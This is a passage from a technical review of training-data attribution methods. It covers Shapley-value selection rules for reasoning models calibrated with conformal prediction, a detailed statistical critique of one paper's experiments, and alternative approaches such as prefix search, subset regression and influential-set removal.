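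The data can be random too. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider hospitals that supply a fresh random batch of 500 patient records for each request. Each draw of batches defines its own game, so a hospital's Shapley value varies between draws. Averaging the exact values over m independent draws divides their variance by m. Estimating each value from M sampled orders adds sampling variance, which shrinks as M grows and is also divided by m.

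Jia and Pei's small example has three players, two draws of the data and two orders per draw. The third player's estimate is 4.5 in one draw and 2.5 in the other, so the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 2. Some of that variance probably comes from using so few orders rather than from the data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues measured a similar effect for single examples. They placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets from the same source and computed its value in each with FreeShap. With 500 examples per set, between 18% and 56% of the 50 examples, depending on the dataset, were helpful in some sets and harmful in others. With 2,000 per set, the range was 44% to 66%. Leave-one-out scores were less stable in almost every comparison. Some of these changes must be estimation error in values close to zero, but a confidence bound computed on one training set does not cover the variation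 between sets. This variation matters for setting a fair price for data, but less for tracing an answer that a model has already given, because the training set is then fixed.

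## What happened when the method was tested on reasoning models?

The selection rule comes from a paper mainly about how far to trust reasoning models. Li and colleagues first make a model return a set of candidate answers instead of one, and calibrate the procedure so that the set contains a right answer often enough. They then use the Shapley values, lower bounds and selection rule to find the training data that explain why the set for a particular question contains a right answer.

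### Sets of reasoning and answers

The first part is a form of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that return several possible answers and use questions with known answers to control how often the right one is missing. A classifier can check every possible label, but a language model's possible texts are too many to list, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples candidates one at a time and calibrates when to stop.

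Li and colleagues adapt this procedure to candidates that consist of a written-out reasoning trace and a final answer:

1. Generate a candidate.
2. Discard it if the average log-probability of its tokens (the word pieces that a model writes) is below a threshold λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. Find the candidate in the set with the highest average log-probability. Stop if that average is at least λ₂ and the model, given the candidate's reasoning, assigns its answer a probability of at least λ₃.
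4. Otherwise generate another candidate, up to a maximum of 16.

The purpose of λ₃ is to tie the answer to the reasoning, but it only measures the model's confidence. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture and then subtracts correctly can be very confident in its wrong answer. Quach and colleagues also reject candidates that are too similar to earlier ones. Li and colleagues drop this check, so a set of three candidates may contain the same answer three times.

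### Calibrating the thresholds

Li and colleagues choose the thresholds with a method from *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats every combination of thresholds as a hypothesis. They run the model with each combination on 1,500 calibration questions and count a question as a failure if no candidate in its set has both the right answer and acceptable reasoning. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so they can compute the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were α. A combination passes if that probability is small enough.

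Testing many combinations raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The method therefore makes each test strict enough that the chance of any bad combination passing is at most ε, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2. They then choose the passing combination with the smallest sets. If none passes, the procedure abstains.

With α = 0.5, a single combination would pass with up to 733 failures in 1,500. If there were 1,000 combinations and each got an equal share of ε, the limit would be about 680 failures.

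The main dataset was CLEVR-Math, which pairs pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with arithmetic questions. With the model LMM-R1, the new method's failure rate stayed below α at all three levels tested, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The failure rate of an earlier method, CP-Router, exceeded α in several settings. At α = 0.4, the new method's sets had 2.76 candidates on average, compared with 5.00 for CP-Router.

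*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites several recent papers that calibrate when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when to reject an agent's attempt at a task. Tracing a set's success back to the training data is more unusual than this kind of calibrated stopping.

### When does a coalition succeed?

For one test question, v(S) is 1 if the set of candidates from a model trained on S includes at least one with the right answer and acceptable reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

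This test is more lenient than checking whether the model gives the right answer, because the model gets up to 16 attempts. If a model guessed at random among ten possible counts, 27% of the time three guesses would include the right one, and 16 guesses would include it 81% of the time. A coalition can therefore be sufficient by this definition even if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Recalibration can also make useful data look harmful. With α = 0.5, the procedure looks for the smallest sets that fail on no more than about half the questions. A better model can meet that target with smaller sets, which may omit the right answer to a question that a weaker model's larger sets covered. Adding good data would then change v from 1 to 0.

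### What counts as acceptable reasoning

Li and colleagues accept a reasoning trace if its ROUGE-L score against the reference trace is above 0.2. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them, and comparing its length with the lengths of the two texts.

Suppose the reference is "There are seven objects. Two are red spheres. Subtracting them leaves five." A model writes "There are nine objects. Four are blue cubes. Subtracting them leaves five." Each text has twelve words, and eight of them match in order, so the score is 0.67, more than three times the cut-off. The answer is also right, so the candidate counts as a success, even though the first two numbers, the colour and the shape are wrong. A model that writes only "7 − 2 = 5" scores 0 and fails.

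Quach and colleagues also use ROUGE-L but set higher cut-offs, which they chose by checking examples by hand. They require a score of 0.35 for a news summary and 0.4 for a single sentence from one. For short factual answers, they require an exact match. Li and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.2 empirically and point out that another verifier could replace ROUGE-L.

This check is too lenient to show that the selected data taught the model to reason correctly. A training example could receive credit for teaching the model the phrasing of the reference traces.

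### First examples, then steps

The selection rule runs twice, first on training examples and then on the reasoning steps inside the selected examples. For each coalition of steps, the training data contain only those steps.

Running the first stage on the whole dataset would take too long, so Li and colleagues propose a shortcut. They divide the training examples into groups, use a few sampled orders to find one group for which v is 1, and then estimate Shapley values only for the examples in that group.

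This shortcut changes what the values mean. The chosen group already produces a success, so it is a sufficient coalition before the main sampling begins, and the Shapley values only help to shrink it. They also don't account for examples outside the group. Suppose each of 300 groups contains one example that is enough on its own. Each of these examples has a Shapley value of 1 within its own group but 1/300 in the full dataset. An example can therefore have a high value in its group even when hundreds of examples elsewhere would work equally well.

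### The experiment

Li and colleagues tested the attribution on CLEVR-Math with two small open models, LMM-R1 (3 billion parameters) and R1-Onevision (7 billion). They used a version of the dataset from *Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which has 35,000 training examples with written-out reasoning. They set aside 1,500 of these for calibration and drew 100 questions from the separate test set.

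As described earlier, the tests used α = t = 0.5, with 256 random orders and δ = 0.25 in each stage, and influence-function updates in place of training. As a baseline, Li and colleagues picked examples or steps at random and gave them the same training and sampling budget.

The task isn't especially hard for models of this size. Tan and colleagues found that two general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered 75.9% and 74.6% of the questions correctly without training on the task.

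They also found that training on the reasoning traces can lower accuracy. It raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL-2B, from 82.4% to 85.5%, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 98.6% to 87.3%. So on at least 11% of the questions, the larger model went from a right answer to a wrong one after training on the full data. The attribution study used different models, and the score here is accuracy on single answers, but the result means it is unsafe to assume that v is monotone on this dataset, so Li and colleagues are right to use a radius that allows for negative contributions.

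The results of the attribution were:

| Players and model | Highest Shapley value: selected | Highest Shapley value: random | Success rate: selected | Success rate: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, LMM-R1 | 0.433 | 0.042 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Examples, R1-Onevision | 0.356 | 0.021 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Steps, LMM-R1 | 0.739 | 0.020 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Steps, R1-Onevision | 0.589 | 0.006 | 0.750 | 0 |

The success rate is the share of trials in which the selected data were enough for the set to contain a correct answer with acceptable reasoning.

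### Large values and a weak baseline

The top of a list sorted by Shapley value will nearly always have a higher value than a random pick, so the comparison with the baseline isn't informative. The size of the values is more informative. If v were pure noise, with every evaluation a coin flip, the highest of about 110 estimates would typically be around 0.11 after 256 orders. The observed averages of 0.433 and 0.356 are well above this, so a single example often had a real effect on the measured score.

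The difference in success rates is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even the least certain comparison, five successes in six trials against none in six, would arise less than 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The random baseline failed in all of its roughly 30 trials. It should have succeeded sometimes if fresh sampling often turned a failure into a success by luck, or if any example could teach the expected phrasing, so both explanations seem unlikely.

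However, random selection is an easy baseline to beat. Li and colleagues chose it because they knew of no earlier attribution method for reasoning models. They could have compared their selection with the training examples most similar to the test question, or with the examples that each succeed when tried alone. The second comparison would be especially useful, because it takes only one evaluation per example.

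### Do the success rates confirm the guarantee?

Li and colleagues compare the success rates with 1 − δ = 0.75 and conclude that the experiments verify their guarantee, but there were too few trials to support this. The paper describes eight trials per experiment, and the counts can be worked out from its standard errors, because a success rate p over n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)). The reported 0.833 ± 0.167 fits five successes in six trials, 0.875 ± 0.125 fits seven in eight, and 0.750 ± 0.164 fits six in eight. A rate of 1.000 ± 0 fits any number of trials.

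The exact binomial intervals are wide:

| Players and model | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, LMM-R1 | 5 of 6 | 0.36 to 0.996 |
| Examples, R1-Onevision | 8 of 8, if there were eight trials | 0.63 to 1 |
| Steps, LMM-R1 | 7 of 8 | 0.47 to 0.997 |
| Steps, R1-Onevision | 6 of 8 | 0.35 to 0.97 |

Every interval includes 0.75, along with values well below it. A method with a true success rate of 0.5 would succeed in at least six of eight trials 14% of the time. Eight trials could not have confirmed the guarantee at the usual 95% confidence level, because a method with a true rate of exactly 0.75 would succeed in all eight 10% of the time. Confirming the guarantee would take at least 11 successes in a row, or more than 60 trials if the true rate were 0.875.

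The paper doesn't explain why the first row has six trials instead of eight. If the rule returned no coalition in the other two, the success rate over all eight would be 0.625. Leaving out such trials would be fair for testing the theorem, which covers only coalitions the rule returns, but a user would want to know how often the rule returns none.

The 0.75 is also a lower limit on the probability that all the bounds on credit hold, whereas the measured rate is how often the selected data worked. For a monotone value and about 110 players, a bound could fail only if some estimate were more than seven standard errors too high (more than five even if every evaluation were a coin flip). The four unsuccessful trials in the table therefore need another explanation. The rule may have returned nothing, a coalition may have had enough credit without being sufficient, or the model may have missed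 the answer through random sampling. The second explanation would mean that ξ, the allowance in Theorem 3.2 for coalitions that perform worse than their credit, is large.

The guarantee for both stages together falls to 50%, or to 56% if the second stage draws fresh orders. The paper reports each stage's success rate but not the rate for passing both.

### Could the rule have selected these examples?

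The reported Shapley values are hard to reconcile with the selection rule. The radius b depends on the number of players, which the paper doesn't give for this experiment. In a separate test of running time, Li and colleagues divided the data into 60 to 300 groups. With 300 groups, each would hold about 112 of the 33,500 examples left after calibration, and b would be 0.23. It would be 0.26 with 60 groups and 0.31 without grouping.

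Even with the smallest of these groups, one example needs an estimate of at least 0.73 to reach t = 0.5 alone. Two examples need estimates that add up to at least 0.96, and three cannot reach t unless other examples have negative estimates. So if no estimates are negative, the rule returns a coalition only when the highest estimate is at least 0.48.

For R1-Onevision, the highest value averaged 0.356, so in at least one trial it was 0.356 or lower. In such a trial, the rule should have returned nothing, but the reported success rate is 100%. Negative estimates could explain this success rate only if they added up to −0.42 or less, and at least four examples would also need estimates as high as 0.356.

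The explanation may be that the reported values are lower bounds rather than estimates, or that there were far fewer players than the running-time test suggests. Li and colleagues may also have tested the highest-ranked examples whether or not their bounds reached the threshold. In that case, the results would show that the ranking finds useful examples, but they wouldn't test the selection rule.

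The figures for LMM-R1 are barely possible. If the highest value was near zero in the one unsuccessful trial, it would have averaged 0.52 in the other five.

The figures fit the rule much better at the level of steps. A selected example might have five reasoning steps, which gives b = 0.17, and a single step then passes if its estimate is at least 0.67. LMM-R1's average of 0.739 is above this threshold. R1-Onevision's average of 0.589 ± 0.119 is below it, but two of its eight trials were unsuccessful. If the highest value was zero in those two trials and about 0.79 in the other six, the average would be 0.589 with a standard error of 0.13, close to the reported 0.119.

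### Thresholds and training behind each evaluation

The proof doesn't use the theorem's condition that every model's calibration is valid, but the condition matters for interpreting the result. If a selected coalition's thresholds are invalid, the coalition may succeed on the test question while its model fails on more than a fraction α of questions in general.

Each calibration may go wrong with probability 0.2, so the union bound gives no guarantee for five or more models. With 112 players and 256 orders, there are about 28,700 evaluations. Covering all of them would lower the limit on failures surprisingly little. In the earlier example with 1,000 threshold combinations, it would fall from about 680 failures in 1,500 to about 640.

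The main obstacle to calibrating every model would be the computation. Each calibration takes up to 24,000 generated answers, so explaining a single test question would take up to 690 million. Li and colleagues count only one calibration in their total, which suggests that they reused one model's thresholds. The paper doesn't say which model.

The R1-Onevision results are also open to doubt. Li and colleagues tested the model's calibration on CLEVR-Math only at α = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but did the attribution at α = 0.5 without explaining the difference. At α = 0.5, the procedure abstains if no combination of thresholds keeps the model's failure rate below 50%. The paper doesn't define v for a coalition whose model abstains.

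It is also unclear how the models were trained for the final test. The results section describes fine-tuning on the selected data, but the list of settings describes influence-function updates "instead of full fine-tuning". If the final test used real fine-tuning, it is independent evidence that the selected data are enough. But if it used the same updates as the search, the success rates show only that the approximation is self-consistent, and real training on the same examples could give a different result.

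### Unreported results

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few datasets and only models that take both images and text. They also tested their prediction sets on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and on a third model, LLaVA-CoT, but they report attribution results only for CLEVR-Math and the two smaller models.

The paper's most important omissions are how many examples or steps the selection rule chose, how often it returned a coalition at all, and how large ξ was. Without the coalition sizes, we can't tell whether the method found one decisive example or kept much of the group it started with. ξ would take more work to measure, but the failing coalitions in the sampled orders would already give a rough lower limit.

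*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this kind of check easier by reporting both the size of the selected set and the number of failures. It divides the training data into 12 groups, always selects the three with the highest estimated Shapley values, and looks up the recorded score of a model retrained on them. It also checks whether the three groups supply all three relations that the task requires. With 160 observations, its best method selected a complete set in five of ten cases with one random seed and in seven of ten with another. Two of the alternatives selected a complete set in only 20% of cases on average, although one of them reached 75% with 64 observations.

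The same information would show whether the successes in Li and colleagues' study came from the rule or only from the ranking. No public code, published reply or later version of the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

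## What other methods find a small set of data behind an output?

The simplest way to find out whether a coalition is sufficient is to train a model on it and check its output. If training is deterministic and the value is all-or-nothing, one training run shows whether the coalition is sufficient for that output. This test has no failure probability and does not depend on the size of ξ, the allowance in Li and colleagues' theorem for coalitions that perform worse than their credit.

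### Searching along a ranked list

The same test can be used to choose how far down a ranked list to go. If v is monotone and the first k players on the list are sufficient, so are the first k + 1. As long as the full model gives the right answer, a binary search can therefore find the shortest sufficient *prefix*, the smallest number of players from the top of the list that is sufficient. The first run trains on the top half of the list. If the model succeeds, the next run uses fewer players, and if it fails, the next run uses more. The search takes about log₂ n training runs, which is 7 for 100 players and 16 for 35,000. Using 256 random orders takes up to 25,600 runs for 100 players and nine million for 35,000.

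The search succeeds in two cases where the threshold rule failed. With five essential sources, it keeps going until it has all five. In the rare-fact example, it finds that A alone fails and returns A with one formatting example. If v isn't monotone, the search may miss a shorter prefix, but it still returns a coalition whose model gave the right answer.

The shortest prefix can contain players that contribute nothing. If the ranking of the four sources is B, A, C, D, the search returns {A, B}, although A is enough. Repeating the search fixes this:

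1. Find the shortest sufficient prefix and keep its last player. The prefix fails without that player, so no sufficient coalition inside the prefix can omit it.
2. Search again among the players above it, adding the kept players to every prefix, and keep the last player of the new prefix too.
3. Stop when the kept players are sufficient on their own.

If v is monotone, every player in the result is needed. Finding k players takes about k log₂ n runs, or roughly 300 for 20 players out of 35,000. The result isn't always the smallest sufficient coalition. For example, the ranking B, C, A, D leads to {B, C}.

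The search can use any ranking, including one that takes little compute, such as similarity to the question, but a good ranking keeps the prefix short. The Shapley bounds provide a ranking and also shares of credit, which the search can't supply and which someone paying contributors needs. The bounds don't provide evidence that a coalition is sufficient, but one training run on that coalition does.

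Training on the selected data can reveal failures that the scores don't show. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) selected between 500 and 5,000 training images by their ordinary influence scores and trained a small network from scratch on each selection. The network did worse than one trained on random images because the selections left out whole classes.

Direct tests take even less compute for the reasoning steps that a model writes while answering, because they require no training. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) keeps a subset of the steps and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A stricter version requires the model's output probabilities to stay nearly the same too. The smallest subset that passes need not be unique, as with sufficient coalitions of training data.

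### Regression on random subsets

When nobody has a ranking and only a few sources matter, a regression can find them with fewer models than there are sources. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, proceed as follows:

1. Pick an inclusion rate p at random from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. Include each source independently with probability p, train a model on the result and record its score.
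3. Repeat this for M subsets.
4. Regress the scores on which sources were present, using LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero.

The regression codes a source as 1/p when it is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent, up to a common scale. Each coefficient estimates what the source adds to a random subset, averaged equally over the four rates, again up to scale. In the four-source example, A's expected contribution is 1 − p², which averages 0.70 over the four rates. B adds 1 only if C is present and A is absent, so its expected contribution averages 0.20, as does C's. The three values sum to 1.10 instead of 1, so they lack efficiency, the property the threshold rule relies on.

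Drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1, as in Owen's method, would give exact Shapley values on average, but the codes become arbitrarily large near the two ends. Lin, Zhang and colleagues therefore draw p between ε and 1 − ε. They prove that, for a monotone v, this shifts the vector of values by a distance of at most 4ε + 2√(2ε). This bound is 0.32 even when ε = 0.01.

If only k of the n sources have an effect, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k log n. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't give a numerical radius like b. In practice, the method limits false picks by pairing each real source with a decoy that had no effect on any training set. It keeps only the sources whose coefficients exceed those of their decoys by a sufficient margin.

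To test this, Lin, Zhang and colleagues planted data that caused particular wrong predictions, so they knew which sources were responsible. Precision is the share of selected sources that they had planted, and recall is the share of planted sources that the method selected. The numbers of models below come from their formula.

| Sources | Planted | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
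| 4,960 images | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| 3,578 users' handwriting | 10 | 1,890 | 100% | 78.9% |
| 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 images, fine-tuned | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

The results in the last row come from fine-tuning the full model on each subset instead of training from scratch, which made more runs practical. For comparison, a single random order of 50,000 images requires 50,000 models. The subset models can be reused for any number of questions, because the choice of subsets doesn't depend on the question. *STRIDE* (2026) is a more recent method of this kind, based on sparse recovery from perturbed subsets.

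A selected source is therefore very likely to be a real cause, but the selection can miss almost half of the causes. The selected images might still be sufficient, because some planted images may be redundant, but precision and recall don't measure that. In an experiment on ordinary predictions, deleting the selected images lowered the prediction's score significantly more than deleting random ones, but this didn't test whether the selected images were sufficient.

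The inclusion rates can also hide a dependence on common data. In the rare-fact example, a subset that includes at least a fifth of the 99 formatting examples on average will almost always contain at least one. The regression would therefore give the rare fact nearly all the credit and the formatting examples almost none. It would select {A}, but training on {A} alone fails to produce the output.

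### Sets to keep and sets to remove

Other methods look for the smallest set of data whose removal changes the output. In the four-source example, that set is either {A, B} or {A, C}, while the smallest sufficient coalition is {A}.

If v is monotone, the sufficient coalitions determine which removals destroy the answer, and vice versa. Removing data destroys the answer exactly when it takes at least one member from every sufficient coalition. The minimal sufficient coalitions are {A} and {B, C}, so a removal that destroys the answer must take A and at least one of B and C. Conversely, a coalition is sufficient exactly when it contains a member of every set whose removal would destroy the answer. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this relationship for the input features behind a prediction, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) builds on it.

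The smallest set of sources that can produce an answer may differ greatly in size from the smallest set whose removal destroys it. If the model needs all five of its sources to produce the answer, removing any one of them destroys it. If the data contains 100 duplicates of a source and any one copy is enough, all 100 must be removed to destroy the answer. A small removal set shows that a prediction is fragile, but not that the removed data could produce it.

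*Datamodels* (2022) looks for small sets of training images whose removal would make a network misclassify a given test image. A datamodel is a linear function that predicts how confidently a network will classify one test image, given which training images it learned from. After fitting the function to networks trained on random subsets of the training data, the method removes the images with the largest weights (the top 10, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on) and retrains after each removal. It uses the results to estimate how many images must be removed to change the classification from right to wrong, then adds 20% to that number as a safety margin.

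For 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images, about half of the estimated removal sets had 250 images or fewer. A fifth had fewer than 40, while the best alternative method had to remove more than 600 training images to get a fifth of the test images misclassified. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases. A confirmed set gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest such set, since a smaller one might also work.

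*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* uses influence functions to estimate how deleting each training point would change the predicted probability, which avoids training on many subsets. It then adds up the largest changes until the prediction should flip. An improved version updates the model for the proposed removal and searches within that set for a smaller one. In one case, deleting a single superficially similar negative review corrected the model's prediction for a positive film review.

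The method used logistic regression on five text-classification tasks. For film reviews represented by word counts, it proposed a set for 78% of test reviews, and retraining confirmed essentially all of these sets. For tweets represented by features from the language model BERT, it proposed a set for 90% of test tweets, but retraining confirmed that the prediction flipped for only 68% of test tweets, so about a quarter of the proposed sets failed.

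The same approach works for data other than training examples. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies it to the human votes used to rank language models on leaderboards, and finds that dropping a small fraction of the votes can change the top ranks.

### When separate influences don't add up

Adding up individual influences can fail even in linear regression. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study the problem of finding the k data points whose removal changes a chosen quantity most. The usual greedy method scores every point separately and takes the top k. They identify three reasons why it can choose the wrong set:

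- *Leverage.* A point's leverage h, between 0 and 1, measures how unusual its inputs are. The true effect of deleting the point is 1/(1 − h) times the influence estimate, so the method underestimates the most unusual points the most.
- *Amplification.* If there are c identical points, each with leverage h, deleting them all has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. For two points with leverage 0.4, that is six times the effect, not twice.
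- *Cancellation.* Deleting two points that each have a large effect can change the result less than deleting only one of them.

An *adaptive* greedy method deletes the most influential point, refits the model, and scores the remaining points again. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it did better than the ordinary version for every set size in a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. It can still fail because it never reverses a deletion, so it can't find the best set if that set doesn't include the most influential single point.

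All-or-nothing values make this worse. In the four-source example, no single deletion changes the answer, so neither greedy method has a basis for choosing where to start.

Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodeling score, which is used to measure the accuracy of *SurrogateSHAP* and other methods. The score is based on summed credit, so it may favour methods that wrongly assume additivity.

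### An exact method for regressions with one slope

For one class of problems, there is now a fast method that always finds the most influential set. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, consider regressions that estimate a single slope after subtracting the effects of other variables. Let xᵢ be what remains of the input for observation i, and rᵢ its prediction error in the full regression. Deleting a set S lowers the slope by exactly

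(the sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (the sum of xᵢ² over the observations left).

The numerator and the denominator are each simple sums, but their ratio isn't, so adding up separate effects fails. Konrad and Kuschnig use a method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. They start with a guess η for the best possible ratio and give each observation the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ². They select the k observations with the highest scores, compute the ratio for that set, use it as the new η, and repeat until the set stops changing. For a fixed η, the k observations with the highest scores maximise the numerator minus η times the denominator, and this maximum is zero only when η is the best ratio.

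Suppose three observations have xᵢrᵢ of 3, 2 and −5, and xᵢ² of 1, 5 and 4, and k is 1. With η = 0, the first observation has the highest score, and its ratio is 3/9, or 0.33. With η = 0.33, the scores are 3.33, 3.67 and −3.67, so the second observation has the highest score, and its ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. With η = 0.4, the second observation still has the highest score, so the search ends. A greedy method that ignores the denominator would have chosen the first observation.

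Konrad and Kuschnig checked the method against complete enumeration in more than 10,000 simulated datasets per design, and it always found the best set. Selecting 100,000 observations out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds. In each of the seven microcredit trials they analysed, deleting 15 or fewer observations was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In the Mongolian trial, an early selection kept the greedy method far from the best set as k increased.

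Running the method for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on also gives the smallest set of data points whose removal flips a prediction, as long as the prediction depends on one such slope. The closest application to language models is a model that predicts the similarity of two sentences from fixed numerical representations, with only the slope fitted to data. The result of retraining a neural network doesn't have this simple ratio form, so the method isn't exact for neural networks.

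### Choosing input types by upper bounds

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also combines Shapley values, confidence bounds and selection, but uses them to find which *modalities* are most useful for a new patient. The modalities, which are types of input such as different brain scans, are the players.

They fit a model for every subset of modalities on half of the data. On the other half, where they know the outcomes, they compute exact Shapley values for each case, using the reduction in prediction error as the value function. They then fit upper and lower limits for these values as functions of the inputs. For a new case, they select up to q modalities with the highest positive upper limits. The user fixes q in advance, as with k in top-k identification.

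These intervals measure how much a modality's usefulness varies between cases. They don't cover error from sampling orders, because the method has few enough modalities to fit a model on every subset instead. That takes 8 models for the three types of brain data in one experiment, and 512 for images of digits cut into nine patches. With 100 training sources, it would take 2¹⁰⁰ models.

The guarantee compares the selected set with the best set of at most q modalities. It relies on modalities being nearly independent of one another, both overall and among cases with the same outcome. For classification, Chandy and colleagues use this to show that the expected score of any set of up to q modalities is within 2qε of its members' total Shapley value, where ε is small if the dependence is weak. (For regression, they assume a linear model with normally distributed inputs instead.)

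If every interval contains the true credit, the selected modalities' upper limits add up to at least the credit of the best set, because the selection maximizes that total. Their lower limits add up to that total minus the widths of their intervals, so their credit is below the best set's by at most the total width. Converting credit to score adds an error of up to 2qε for each of the two sets, so the selected set's expected score is below the best by at most 4qε plus that total width.

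The threshold rule needs a weaker assumption about additivity than the method of Chandy and colleagues. Its ξ limits only how far a score can fall below the credit, while their method also limits how far a score can rise above it. In the four-source example, ξ is 1/6, but the upper limit has to be 2/3, because B and C together score 1 with a third of the credit.

Chandy and colleagues' guarantee is also relative. It can hold even if the best q modalities predict badly, whereas the threshold rule is meant to reach an absolute level of success. Ranking by upper limits can also favour modalities whose values are uncertain. For example, a modality with an interval from −0.2 to 0.6 ranks above one with an interval from 0.4 to 0.5.

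The stated guarantee is very loose in the digit experiment. It uses a general formula instead of the actual interval widths. If the largest kernel value is 1, as it is for the common Gaussian kernel, this formula allows a loss of more than 20 per modality, but no set of patches in the experiment can have an expected score above about 2.3. The actual widths may be much smaller, and using them would give a more informative guarantee. The independence assumption is also doubtful for neighbouring patches of the same digit.

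In the table, k is the number of players that a method selects or that have an effect, and "removal" means deleting data before training.

| Method | Question answered | Trainings needed | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | Is this coalition sufficient? | 1 | Deterministic training | Certain, for this output |
| Prefix search | How far down a ranking must one go? | About log₂ n | Monotone v | Shortest sufficient prefix |
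| Repeated prefix search | Which coalition is sufficient with no member to spare? | About k log₂ n | Monotone v | Every member is needed |
| Threshold rule | Which top-ranked players hold credit t? | Up to M × n | Independent orders, and a small ξ for sufficiency | Credit of at least t, with error probability at most δ |
| Regression on random subsets | Which few players have an effect? | Proportional to k log n | Few players matter | Small error with high probability, constant unspecified |
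| Datamodel-guided removal | Which small removal flips the prediction? | Many random subsets, then a few per output | Effects are roughly additive | Upper limit on the smallest removal, if retraining confirms it |
| Exact influential sets | Which k removals change a slope most? | 1 regression | Single-slope regression | Exact best set |
| Conformal Shapley intervals | Which q modalities predict best? | 2ⁿ | Nearly independent modalities | Limited loss compared with the best set, with high probability |
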